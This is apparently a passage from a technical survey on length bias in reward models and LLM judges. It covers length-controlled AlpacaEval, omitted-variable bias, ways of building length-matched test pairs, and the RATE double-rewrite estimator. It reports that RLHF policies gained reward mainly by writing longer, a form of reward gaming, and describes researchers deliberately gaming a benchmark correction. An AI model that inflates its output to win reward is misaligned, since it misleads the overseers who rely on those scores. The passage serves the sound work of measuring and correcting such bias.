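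If the policy had learned to write better responses of every length, reward would have risen within length bands. On WebGPT, reward rose by only 0.02 within bands, or 2% of the total gain. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where responses had little room to grow because they were already close to the maximum length before training.

The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks because the WebGPT policy rarely wrote responses as short as its old ones after training, so few length bands held enough responses from before and after training. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for moving away from the original policy, which kept the average length at 120 tokens. The total gain was then 0.20, and 15% of it remained within bands, so most of the gain still came with extra length.

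The rest of the gain may still reflect better answers, because holding length fixed excludes any improvement that requires more words. For example, if a policy learns to add advice about freezing bread to its answers about stale bread, the answers improve but also move into a longer length band, so the analysis attributes the improvement to length.

In a further experiment, Singhal and colleagues dropped the learned reward model and rewarded length alone:

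$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{T} - 1\right|$$

where $T$ is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. The reward is highest at the target and falls on either side. Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, then compared the trained policies with the original one. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

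This reflects badly on the learned reward models, which barely improved on length alone, but it doesn't show that the annotators judged only by length. The length-only policy on WebGPT averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of the other policy's responses. Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight responses from the original policy and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. They suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original policy ruled out repetitive filler, so the easiest way to write more was to be more descriptive. Without the penalty, responses grew to 167 tokens and won 53%.

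Hu and colleagues' AdapAlpaca holds length roughly fixed in each comparison. The judge compares a test response with a GPT-4 reference from the same 200-word range, so a 150-word response is no longer compared with a 360-word one.

They used it to examine direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a policy on a preference dataset without a separate reward model. The smallest of their TÜLU 2 chatbots wrote 204 words on average before this training and 283 after. Its win rate rose by 4.7 points against the usual references but by only 3.2 against references of similar length. For the largest model, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore remains after matching for length.

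Matching has drawbacks, however. The ranges are so wide that a 20-word response and a 190-word one count as similar in length. The references also differ in more than length. GPT-4 may pad when it has to write at least 800 words about a simple question, which makes the reference easier for a long test response to beat. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that stretching or shortening a response to fit a range can change its quality.

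### Subtracting length with a regression

AlpacaEval, the benchmark behind Hu and colleagues' experiments, has a correction of its own. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the reference responses. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ wins} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_0}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta \ell}{s}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_0)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

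Here $m$ is the model under evaluation, and the subscript 0 marks the model that wrote the references. The first term describes how much better $m$ is in general. In the length term, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two responses, and $s$ is the standard deviation of such differences. Because tanh levels off, going from 100 to 300 extra words matters more than going from 900 to 1,100. The last term accounts for instructions that suit one model better than the other, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$.

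To get the length-controlled win rate, they set $\Delta\ell$ to zero and average over the instructions:

$$100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_0 + (\psi_m - \psi_0)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose the model term is −0.4, $\phi_m$ is 1, and the response is one standard deviation longer than the reference. If we leave out the instruction term, the model wins with probability $\sigma(-0.4 + 0.76) \approx 0.59$. Setting the length term to zero lowers this probability to $\sigma(-0.4) \approx 0.40$. In this regression, the model's lead over the reference comes from the length term.

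The correction makes the benchmark much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and the ranking from human votes in Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase fell just short of conventional statistical significance ($p = 0.07$). Those voters may also have a length preference, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the regression removes the right amount of the length effect.

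Dubois and colleagues also tried to game their own method. They cut most of GPT-4's responses down to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the reference and about as long. The cut responses lost because they had almost no content, but the regression attributed the losses to length because short responses lost and long ones won. The correction therefore raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of $\phi_m$ brought the corrected rate down to 12.2%. A simpler correction, which averages a model's win rates on responses longer and shorter than the reference, was far easier to game.

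Even an ordinary model's responses can all be longer than the references. The data then contain no comparisons at equal length, so the regression has to extrapolate. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this concern about one of its own models, whose responses grew by an average of 1,883 characters during training.

Hu and colleagues are more critical, concluding that the length-controlled rate is badly out of line with human preference. GPT-4's concise responses won 10.8% of comparisons when people judged them, but their length-controlled rate was 35.2%. That comparison isn't quite fair, because people saw the concise responses next to much longer references, while the length-controlled rate estimates what would happen at equal length. When Hu and colleagues gave people references of similar length, the concise responses won 29.6%, which is much closer.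 The correction did worse for Llama 3 70B, whose concise responses had a length-controlled rate of 25.7% but won only 7.2% against references of similar length.

Length control remains in use. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports scores from Arena-Hard-v2, a newer benchmark that includes length as a feature in its Bradley–Terry model. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compares two corrections on AlpacaEval. One keeps only prompts for which the two responses differ in length by at most 25%, and the other is a logistic regression for each model. But in at least one case, the order of the models depended on both the correction and the judge.

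Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to the scores of a reward model. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus for a 300-word response by averaging the scores of responses of about 300 words, using a local regression to smooth the result. Subtracting the estimated bonus from each score lowers the average correlation between length and reward from 0.29 to 0.02.

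That drop doesn't show that the method works, because subtracting the average score at each length flattens the relationship whether or not longer responses deserve higher scores. The method is valid only if true quality is unrelated to length, an assumption that Huang and colleagues state. Accuracy against RewardBench's labels is better evidence. The best version of the method raised it by 3.1 points on average, so the length component was reducing accuracy there more than it was helping. For data in which length and quality are related, the researchers offer a setting that subtracts only part of the length bonus.

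### Why the slope does not isolate length

A little algebra shows what all these statistics have in common. Suppose that a reward model's score depends on quality and length:

$$R = aQ + bL$$

$Q$ is everything about a response that deserves reward, $L$ is its length, and $b$ is the reward for length alone. Someone who has only scores and lengths can fit a line through them. The slope of that line is the covariance of reward and length divided by the variance of length:

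$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(R,L)}{\mathrm{var}(L)} = \frac{a\,\mathrm{cov}(Q,L) + b\,\mathrm{var}(L)}{\mathrm{var}(L)} = b + a\,\frac{\mathrm{cov}(Q,L)}{\mathrm{var}(L)}$$

The slope equals $b$ only if the last term, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias, is zero. Quality, the missing variable, meets both conditions that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives for this bias: it affects the outcome and also varies with the variable in the regression.

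Take four responses to the same prompt and a perfect reward model, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so that the reward is simply the quality:

| Length in words | Quality | Reward | Reward minus fitted length effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 300 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |

The covariance of reward and length is 75 and the variance of length is 12,500, so the slope is 0.006 per word, or 0.6 per 100 words. The correlation is 0.95. In five of the six pairs the longer response gets the higher reward, and the sixth is a tie. This reward model would not give a response a higher reward for padding, even though every simple statistic makes it look heavily biased towards length.

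The last column subtracts 0.6 for every 100 words. This correction makes the model worse, because the best response now ranks below a 200-word response of lower quality. It overcorrects because it treats the whole slope as bias. The regression for AlpacaEval is less prone to this problem because its model term absorbs overall differences in quality between models, but it can still overcorrect if a model writes longer responses on the instructions where it does better.

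The error can also hide a bias, since rambling can lower quality enough to offset a reward for length. If quality falls fast enough as responses get longer, the slope and $b$ have opposite signs. A later section describes reward models for which this seems to happen.

The correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT doesn't prove that the reward model rewards length directly. If it didn't ($b = 0$), its estimate of quality would need a correlation of 0.72 with length. That is hard to believe when the dataset's human judges chose the longer answer only 56% of the time. A direct reward for length is the more natural explanation, but these statistics can't show how large it is.

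An obvious remedy is to measure quality and add it to the regression. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) partly does this by modelling users' choices using length, judged accuracy, style and which of 105 language models wrote each response. A response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar one still wins 60% of the time, and 66% for some kinds of prompt. But judged accuracy is an imperfect measure of quality, so the estimated effect of length may include differences in quality that it misses.

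*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates preference data in which a hidden factor makes responses both better and longer, while length itself has no effect on preference. A regression on length and a noisy measure of content still gives length a weight of about 0.53, because length correlates with true quality and so partly compensates for the noise.

Which variables to hold fixed depends on the effect being measured. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* distinguishes a common cause from a mediator, which is a step on the path from cause to effect. Prompt difficulty is a common cause, because a difficult prompt may lead to responses that are both long and highly rewarded. Comparing responses to the same prompt removes its influence. Information is more like a mediator, since extra words can carry extra information, which raises the reward. That increase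 is part of the overall effect of writing more, but a measure of length bias should exclude it.

The slope depends on the dataset as well as the reward model. If quality varies with length differently in two datasets, the same model can have a steep slope on one and a flat slope on the other. Lamparth and colleagues make the same point about any measure of a reward model's linear reliance on a feature. They add that subtracting the measured reliance removes an association found in one dataset, which may not be a causal effect.

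To isolate $b$, one needs two responses of equal quality and different length. The difference in reward between any two responses to a prompt is

$$R_{\text{long}} - R_{\text{short}} = a\,(Q_{\text{long}} - Q_{\text{short}}) + b\,(L_{\text{long}} - L_{\text{short}})$$

If the two responses are equal in quality, the first term is zero and only the reward for length remains. Existing datasets rarely contain such pairs, so researchers write them. When Reber and colleagues estimated how much length affects the scores of several leading reward models, simple comparisons of average scores gave much larger effects than estimates from rewritten responses.

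## How pairs that differ only in length are made

Researchers can get a pair of responses that differ in length and little else by editing one response or by searching existing comparisons for a suitable pair. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that lengthening a response may change its fluency or style even if it adds no information, and that separate responses to one prompt are hard to match in quality.

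### Six methods and their side effects

| Method | Input | Edit | Output | What else tends to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating | A response | Copy or reword part of it and add that part again | The same facts, some of them twice | Fluency, structure |
| Padding | A response | Insert empty phrases | The same facts among filler | Tone, directness |
| Paraphrasing at greater length | A response | Restate each sentence in more words | The same points, spelled out | Information, clarity |
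| Compressing | A long response | Delete filler and merge sentences | The same points in fewer words | Nuance, tone, sometimes formatting |
| Cutting off the end | A long response | Delete everything after a certain sentence | The opening of the response | Completeness, information |
| Mining | A preference dataset | None, only selection | Two real responses, of which the shorter won | Potentially everything |

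Repeating text is the safest way to add words without adding facts, but the result can look like a malfunction, as with the tripled responses that Hu and colleagues tested. Padding looks more natural, but its phrases usually change more than the length. For example, "Great question!" flatters the user, and a closing suggestion to consult a professional adds caution.

A longer paraphrase usually reads better than a padded response, but it is harder to check that only the length has changed. It is difficult to double a response's length by paraphrasing without explaining part of it, and the explanation adds information.

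Compressing a text is useful partly because it makes the edited version the shorter one, whereas padding makes it the longer one. If editing makes any text slightly clumsier, a judge that picks the longer version in both kinds of pair is probably not just reacting to the clumsiness. Another way to control for clumsy editing is to rewrite both versions.

Cutting off the end of a response nearly always removes information, so a good judge should prefer the longer version. *Judging the Judges* uses such pairs to check that judges recognise a complete answer.

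### One answer, four edits

Suppose a user asks how to store fresh basil and gets this 29-word answer:

> Trim the stems and stand the basil in a glass of water. Keep it at room temperature, because the cold blackens the leaves. Change the water every two days.

The answer contains five facts: trim the stems, stand the basil in water, keep it at room temperature, cold blackens the leaves, and change the water every two days. Four of the edits might turn it into these versions:

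| Edit | Edited answer | Words | Facts kept | Facts added | Facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Great question! Storing basil properly is really important. Trim the stems and stand the basil in a glass of water. Keep it at room temperature, because the cold blackens the leaves. Change the water every two days. I hope this helps, and enjoy your basil! | 45 | All five | None | None |
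| Longer paraphrase | Begin by trimming the ends of the stems, and then stand the bunch of basil in a glass of fresh water, as you would with cut flowers. Keep the glass at room temperature rather than in the refrigerator, because cold air turns the leaves black. Replace the water with fresh water every two days. | 54 | All five | Keep it out of the refrigerator; treat it like cut flowers | None |
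| Compressing | Stand trimmed basil in water at room temperature, since cold blackens the leaves. Change the water every two days. | 19 | Water, temperature, effect of cold, water changes | None | Which part to trim |
| Cutting off the end | Trim the stems and stand the basil in a glass of water. | 12 | Trimming, water | None | Temperature, effect of cold, water changes |

Only the padded answer has exactly the same facts as the original, but its tone is different. The longer paraphrase mentions the refrigerator, which the original only implies. A judge could reasonably prefer the paraphrase, since this helps anyone who was about to put the glass there. The compressed answer no longer makes clear whether to trim the stems or the leaves. The 12-word answer leaves out the warning but still seems complete, so a judge would have to know something about basil, or see the original next to it, to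 notice the omission.

### From the repetitive list to handmade items

One of the earliest tests of this kind, the "repetitive list" test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), lengthens answers by repetition. The researchers took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and inserted the new list before the original. A list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the longer answer. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%).

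The researchers also showed the judges pairs of identical answers, and the judges always called a tie, so the failures were not just random choices between answers that the judges considered equal. Few readers would see a list that makes every point twice as an improvement, so a failure rate of 91% is strong evidence of bad judgement. GPT-4 had a low failure rate but might still favor answers with subtler padding. The sample is also small, so a single verdict moves the rate by more than four points.

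The researchers knew that rewriting can change quality. They also wanted to know whether judges favour their own answers, but thought a controlled test would be hard because they couldn't easily reword an answer in another model's style without making it better or worse.

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) made the pairs in *OffsetBias* largely by hand. Their test set, EvalBiasBench, has 80 items for six biases, 17 of them for length. They first ran six judges on existing test sets, looked for what the wrongly preferred responses had in common, and tested each hypothesis on further examples. They then selected, edited or wrote items until all the authors agreed that one response was objectively better and that the worse response had the feature in question.

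In the length items, the worse response is the longer one. One prompt asks for a quick story that includes the words "sailors" and "boat". The shorter story is 62 words long and includes both. The other is three times as long and has a treasure map and a dragon, but no sailors or boat. GPT-4o chose the longer story.

These stories are not a strictly matched pair, because they have different plots and only one follows the instructions. Choosing the longer story also isn't necessarily a sign of length bias. Prometheus 2, a model trained for judging, chose it too and wrote in its explanation that both stories included the required words. Overlooking the flaw looks more like what Zhou and colleagues call an error than a bias.

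Park and colleagues presented every item in both orders, which gave 34 verdicts on length for each judge. GPT-4o was right in 91.2% of them, GPT-3.5 in 20.6%, and Llama 2 70B in none. Four existing reward models scored between 11.8% and 47.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so a score near zero means the judge chose the longer response almost every time.

These scores don't show how often judges make such mistakes in ordinary use. Park and colleagues built the set around patterns that had already misled judges, so a high failure rate is expected. They also acknowledge that chatbots may never produce some of the handwritten deceptive responses.

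Length also matters for the other 63 items, which test for other biases. Park and colleagues found that a judge they had trained became less accurate once the worse response was more than about twice as long as the better one, so they edited the responses in these items to keep each under twice the length of the other. Zhou and colleagues later adopted a similar limit.

### Rewriting thousands of responses

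Zhou and colleagues criticise EvalBiasBench for having only 80 items. They built a larger set, JudgeBiasBench, by rewriting existing comparisons. For length bias, they sampled 500 records from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both responses in each record, making the chosen one more concise and the rejected one more verbose while preserving their content as far as possible. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the new versions, and they kept only the pairs where the model's choice matched the original human label. This left 291 length pairs, fewer than for any other bias in the benchmark.

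It's unclear why the filter removed 42% of the length pairs. Some rewrites probably changed more than length. For example, a shortened response may have lost the explanation that made it better. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have preferred some longer responses because of its own length bias. In that case, the filter removed the pairs most likely to mislead a judge, and the benchmark is easier than it should be. Gemini may also have disagreed with some of the human labels before any rewriting.

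Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, created far more pairs, about 945,000 from 50,000 existing comparisons. About half of them have the same meaning at different lengths, and the rest have different meanings at about the same length. GPT-4o-mini wrote the new versions:

- To change only the length, it added or removed filler, redundant expressions and repeated sentences, paraphrased the text, or changed its format.
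- To change only the meaning, it removed, elaborated or replaced details, or turned figurative expressions into literal ones.

The researchers sorted responses into five length bins, from "very short" to "very long", and treated responses in the same bin as equally long.

Pairs of equal length and different meaning are a useful control. A reward model might give the padded basil answer the same score as the original because padding doesn't affect its scores, or because hardly any difference between responses does. If it also gives the same score to an equally long answer that recommends leaving the basil in the sun without water, its equal scores for the padded pair are no reason to trust it. Kim and colleagues use these pairs mainly to train a reward model to prefer the original to a version with worse content.

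They use the pairs with the same meaning to look for length bias in existing comparisons. Suppose a reward model prefers a 200-word response A to a 100-word response B. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to about the length of B and lengthens B to about the length of A, in several versions each. The reward model then compares each new version with the other original response, and the researchers compute

$$F = \frac{\text{number of reversed preferences}}{\text{number of comparisons}}$$

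If each response has four versions and the reward model's preference changes in five of the eight comparisons, $F$ is 0.625. Kim and colleagues consider a pair length-biased if $F$ is above 0.5. With OpenLLaMA-3B as the reward model, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.4%) were above this threshold.

That doesn't mean that length bias decided nearly half of all preferences, because the test included only comparisons in which the preferred response was clearly longer. If the reward model gives A and B nearly the same score, even a slight change in wording can reverse its preference. Cutting A to half its length may also remove an explanation that made it better than B, and the reward model would then be right to change its preference.

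Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to detect rewrites that had changed the meaning, but it rejected fewer than 1% of the 474,000 pairs that were supposed to have the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini may preserve meaning that reliably, or the classifier may miss small but important changes, such as "every two days" becoming "every ten days".

Formatting can affect a judge's verdict. In *Judging the Judges*, four of five judges strongly preferred text with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose with the same content. If a rewrite adds both words and bullet points, a higher score could be due to either.

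### Pairs that people have already judged

Pairs can also be mined from existing data, which avoids rewriting. To test their method, Kim and colleagues took votes from Chatbot Arena in which the winning response was at least two length bins shorter than the losing one. An existing reward model gave the winner the higher score in 24.9% of these pairs. After further training on the edited pairs, it did so in 49.3%, about what guessing would achieve. The training evidently removed most of the preference for longer responses on these pairs, but the model still couldn't reliably identify the winning response.

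Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *BIASREDUCER* to create a test set called Arena-StyleConflict. They started with 140,000 human comparisons and kept English conversations with a single prompt, no code and a clear winner. From these, they selected 1,000 pairs in which the losing response was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much Markdown formatting. They did not rewrite any text. Five reward models agreed with the voters on 20.3% to 50.7% of the pairs, with an average of 32.8%.

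These scores understate accuracy because the selection also collects mistaken votes. Suppose the longer response is better in 700 of 1,000 comparisons and the shorter one in 300, and voters recognise the better response 80% of the time. The shorter response then wins 380 comparisons, 240 correctly (80% of 300) and 140 by mistake (20% of 700). A perfect judge would agree with the voters on only 63% of a set mined from these 380 comparisons, but on 90% of the 620 that the longer response won.

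The responses in a mined pair can differ in many ways besides length, so mined pairs are poorly suited to measuring a preference for length itself. But real chatbots wrote both responses for real users, so a reward model that fails on these pairs could make the same mistakes in practice.

### Checking the pairs

The simplest check on a pair's lengths is to count the words. *Judging the Judges* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to expand 50 short answers, but 16 of the expansions were shorter than the originals. Relying on the labels "short" and "expanded" would have meant scoring those 16 pairs backwards, so the final analysis uses the actual lengths.

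One way to check whether the content has stayed the same is to split both responses into individual claims, as in the basil example, and mark each one as kept, changed, added or lost. This makes small additions like the refrigerator easy to spot. No such comparison is reported for any of the test sets described here. In the repetitive list test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 not to add anything new, and the classifier used by Kim and colleagues assigns a single label to each pair. A claim-by-claim comparison doesn't capture changes in tone or fluency.

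Responses with the same facts can still differ in quality, so it's best to have people compare them as well. Showing that two responses are equally good takes many judgements. If 20 of 40 people prefer the longer response, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Pooling judgements from many pairs gives a more precise average but can hide pairs in which one response is clearly better.

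Most of the available human checks do not test whether the two responses in a pair are equally good. EvalBiasBench reports that its authors agreed on which response in each item was worse. Arena-StyleConflict has a human vote for the shorter response in every pair. The human labels in JudgeBiasBench refer to the responses before they were rewritten, and a language model confirmed the labels afterwards.

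Length pairs need a human check like the small one *Judging the Judges* includes for formatting. Two people compared 30 pairs of responses with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five LLM judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. This makes it harder to argue that the judges chose Markdown simply because it was more readable. However, the human figure is rough, because the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than expected by chance.

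It also matters which model does the rewriting. If it belongs to the same family as the judge, the judge may like its familiar style. When the rewriter has produced only the longer version, this would look like a preference for length. The test sets handle the problem differently:

- In the repetitive list test, GPT-4 was both the rewriter and one of the judges. It failed least often, so a fondness for its own wording can't have had much effect.
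- In *Judging the Judges*, Gemini 2.5 Flash has both roles. But it wrote the short versions as well as the long ones, so any preference for its own style should largely cancel out.
- Zhou and colleagues used Gemini models for rewriting and filtering, and tested only judges from other families.
- Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for rewriting and tested reward models based on OpenLLaMA.

A judge from a different model family can still be biased, because models can learn to prefer another model's style. Park and colleagues suspect that many judges favour GPT-4's style because GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred responses in their training data.

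An LLM judge should also see each pair in both orders. If the longer response always comes first, a preference for the first response can't be distinguished from a preference for length. This was a serious problem in 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested judges on pairs of similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. Newer judges are much less affected by order. The five tested in *Judging the Judges* favoured neither position by more than four percentage points when both responses were identical. Still, testing both orders only doubles the number of verdicts, and Park and colleagues do it for every item. Reward models don't need this check because they score each response separately.

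## Correcting for what a rewrite changes besides length

Checks can remove the worst pairs from a test set, but almost every rewrite still changes something besides length. When GPT-4o lengthens a hasty forum post, for example, it usually also corrects the spelling and tidies the layout. Reber and colleagues try to make these off-target changes cancel out by rewriting each response twice. They presented the method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), at ICML in 2025.

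### Three estimates of the same effect

RATE estimates the causal effect of one attribute of a response, $W$, on its reward, $R$. For length, a response longer than some threshold has $W = 1$ and a shorter one has $W = 0$. The average treatment effect is $\mathbb{E}[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))]$, where $X$ is a prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the long and short versions of the same response. Reber and colleagues also average the difference over only the responses that were originally long, or only those that were originally short. These averages can differ, because cutting a good long answer may lower its reward by more than padding a short one would raise its reward.

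The naive estimate is the average reward of the long responses in a dataset minus the average reward of the short ones.

For the single-rewrite estimate, a language model supplies the missing version of each response. The researchers used GPT-4o, with an instruction to make the text longer or shorter and change nothing else. If $\mathrm{Re}(y, 1)$ is the lengthened version of a response $y$ and $\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)$ the shortened one, the estimate for that response (leaving the prompt out of the notation) is

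$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{single}} = \begin{cases} R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is short} \\ R(y) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ is long} \end{cases}$$

This always compares a text by GPT-4o with a text by somebody else. The double-rewrite estimate replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite, which has the original's length category again but has also been through GPT-4o:

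$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{double}} = \begin{cases} R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } y \text{ is short} \\ R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ is long} \end{cases}$$

RATE averages these differences over the dataset. The extra step is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost the researchers about $60.

### How a typo cancels out

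Suppose a reward model gives a short answer without typos 1.0, adds 0.1 if the answer is long, and subtracts 0.5 if it has typos, so the true effect of length is 0.1. Suppose also that only the short answers in the dataset have typos, and that the rewriter corrects typos whether it lengthens or shortens an answer.

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
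|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer with typos | 0.5 | 1.1 (long) | 1.0 (short) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Long answer without typos | 1.1 | 1.0 (short) | 1.1 (long) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | | | | 0.35 | 0.1 |

The naive estimate of length's effect is the whole difference between the two answers, 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. A single rewrite lowers the estimate to 0.35, which is still more than three times too high because the short answer gained 0.5 from the spelling correction. In the double-rewrite estimate, neither version has typos.

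If the long answer had typos too, its single-rewrite estimate would be 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. The average of 0.6 and −0.4 is 0.1, which is correct only because the two errors happen to cancel. The average is wrong when long and short responses start out with different flaws, as they often do in real data.

### What the theorem assumes

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is correct under two assumptions. They divide the features of a response into the target attribute $W$, features $Z$ that a rewrite does not change, such as topic and language, and features $\xi$ that it may change by accident, such as spelling and grammar.

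The first assumption is that the accidental changes add to the reward without interacting with anything else in the response:

$$R(X, Y) = R_{W,Z}(X, W, Z) + R_{\xi}(X, \xi)$$

A typo must therefore count against a long answer as much as a short one. The second assumption is that the accidental features of a rewrite are drawn at random from the same distribution whether the rewrite lengthens or shortens the text. GPT-4o's lengthened texts must on average be as well spelled and as neatly formatted as its shortened ones.

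For a response that started out long, the expected difference between the second rewrite and the first is then

$$\big[R_{W,Z}(X,1,Z) + \mathbb{E}R_{\xi}\big] - \big[R_{W,Z}(X,0,Z) + \mathbb{E}R_{\xi}\big] = R_{W,Z}(X,1,Z) - R_{W,Z}(X,0,Z)$$

The two error terms have the same expected value, so they cancel and leave the effect of length. The same steps work for a response that started out short. The estimate is therefore unbiased (right on average) and consistent (it approaches the true effect as the number of responses grows).

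The theorem allows length to matter more for some topics than for others, because $W$ and $Z$ may interact. It also doesn't require a list of the off-target changes, which is an advantage over a regression that needs a measurement of each one. But if an assumption fails, a larger dataset makes the estimate more precise without removing the resulting bias.

The first assumption could fail for length. Headings are useful in a 600-word answer but slightly out of place in a 30-word one. If GPT-4o adds headings to everything it rewrites, and a reward model adds 0.3 to the score of a long answer for having them but only 0.1 to that of a short one, the double-rewrite estimate will be 0.2 too high.

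Such errors are hard to measure. Reber and colleagues define the error of a rewrite as its reward minus the reward of the perfect counterfactual, a response that differs from the original only in length. They acknowledge that they can't measure this error directly because they don't have the perfect counterfactual. *Crome*, a method for training reward models on rewritten answers, has the same problem, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal counterfactuals of a text intractable. Reber and colleagues advise reading samples of the rewrites and adjusting the instructions until the results look right.

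### Tests with a known answer

One way to deal with the missing ground truth is to choose an attribute whose effect is known in advance. In one such test, the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel, and the reviews that start with one contain scrambled words such as "moive" and "adn". The first letter of a review shouldn't affect its reward, so the true effect is close to zero. However, a single rewrite also corrects many of the typos, which makes an opening vowel appear to lower the reward.

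The appendix to the RATE paper includes the scores of four reviews with these typos. Averaged over the four, the single-rewrite estimate is −0.018 and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.0001. The scores lie between about 0.05 and 0.11, so the second rewrite removed a false effect that was large relative to the scores.

In one of the four reviews, GPT-4o corrected the typos in the first sentence and left the rest of the text scrambled. The second rewrite left the same words scrambled, so these errors cancelled as well. This differs slightly from the second assumption, because the second rewrite kept errors from the first instead of making new ones. Errors carried over this way can also cancel, as long as both texts in the comparison have them.

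In two of the four samples, the first rewrite still starts with a vowel. For example, "Up until the last 20 minutes" became "Until the last 20 minutes". The double-rewrite estimate for that review compares two texts with the same first letter, so it would be near zero whatever the true effect was. Because the correct answer in this test is zero, the test can show that a method removes a false effect, but a method that measured nothing would also pass.

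The other test with a known answer concerns length. Reber and colleagues used a DistilBERT classifier, a small language model that labels text as positive or negative, as the reward model. The reward is the classifier's score for how positive a film review is. Because the classifier is very accurate, they assume that length has almost no effect on its output.

They then tied length to sentiment by choosing which reviews to include. The first dataset had 2,287 reviews of each kind: long and positive, short and positive, long and negative, short and negative. Over ten steps they changed the mix until every positive review was long and every negative one short, with 4,574 of each. As the correlation grew, the naive estimate of the effect of length became large, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

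That is good evidence that RATE handles correlations in the data, but weaker evidence that it handles errors in the rewriting, because many of the errors introduced by shortening a text have little effect on a sentiment classifier's score. For example, a glowing film review is still positive after a rewrite deletes the director's name and half the plot, but a reward model that favors informative text might score it much lower.

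The researchers ran a similar test with ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model, on data in which they made helpfulness correlate with complexity. Again, the naive estimate changed with the correlation and RATE's did not. The true effect is unknown here. A correct method should give a stable estimate, but so would a method with the same rewriting error at every level of correlation.

### Length effects in real reward models

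Reber and colleagues applied RATE to three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the naive estimate of the length effect was clearly larger than RATE's. The second model, which Park and colleagues had trained to correct several biases of FsfairX, no longer favoured length but penalised complex writing. ArmoRM had little length bias and did not penalise complex writing.

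They conclude that the length bias of FsfairX may have been "overreported due to non-causal correlations in evaluation". On this view, naive evaluation may account for most of the reported length bias.

Single rewrites can exaggerate the effect as well. For ArmoRM's scores on ELI5, a collection of explanations from the website Reddit, the single and double rewrites gave very different estimates of the effect of length. Eight randomly chosen examples in the appendix give an idea of how this happens:

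| | Examples | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that started out short | 4 | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Answers that started out long | 4 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| All | 8 | 0.019 | 0.002 |

ArmoRM's scores for these texts range from about 0.08 to 0.17, so an effect of 0.019 would matter and one of 0.002 would hardly be noticeable. The longer version scores higher in all eight examples with single rewrites, but in only five with double rewrites. Eight examples are far too few to estimate the effect, since the individual double-rewrite estimates run from −0.009 to 0.010. But they make it plausible that much of the apparent reward for length was a reward for GPT-4o's tidier prose.

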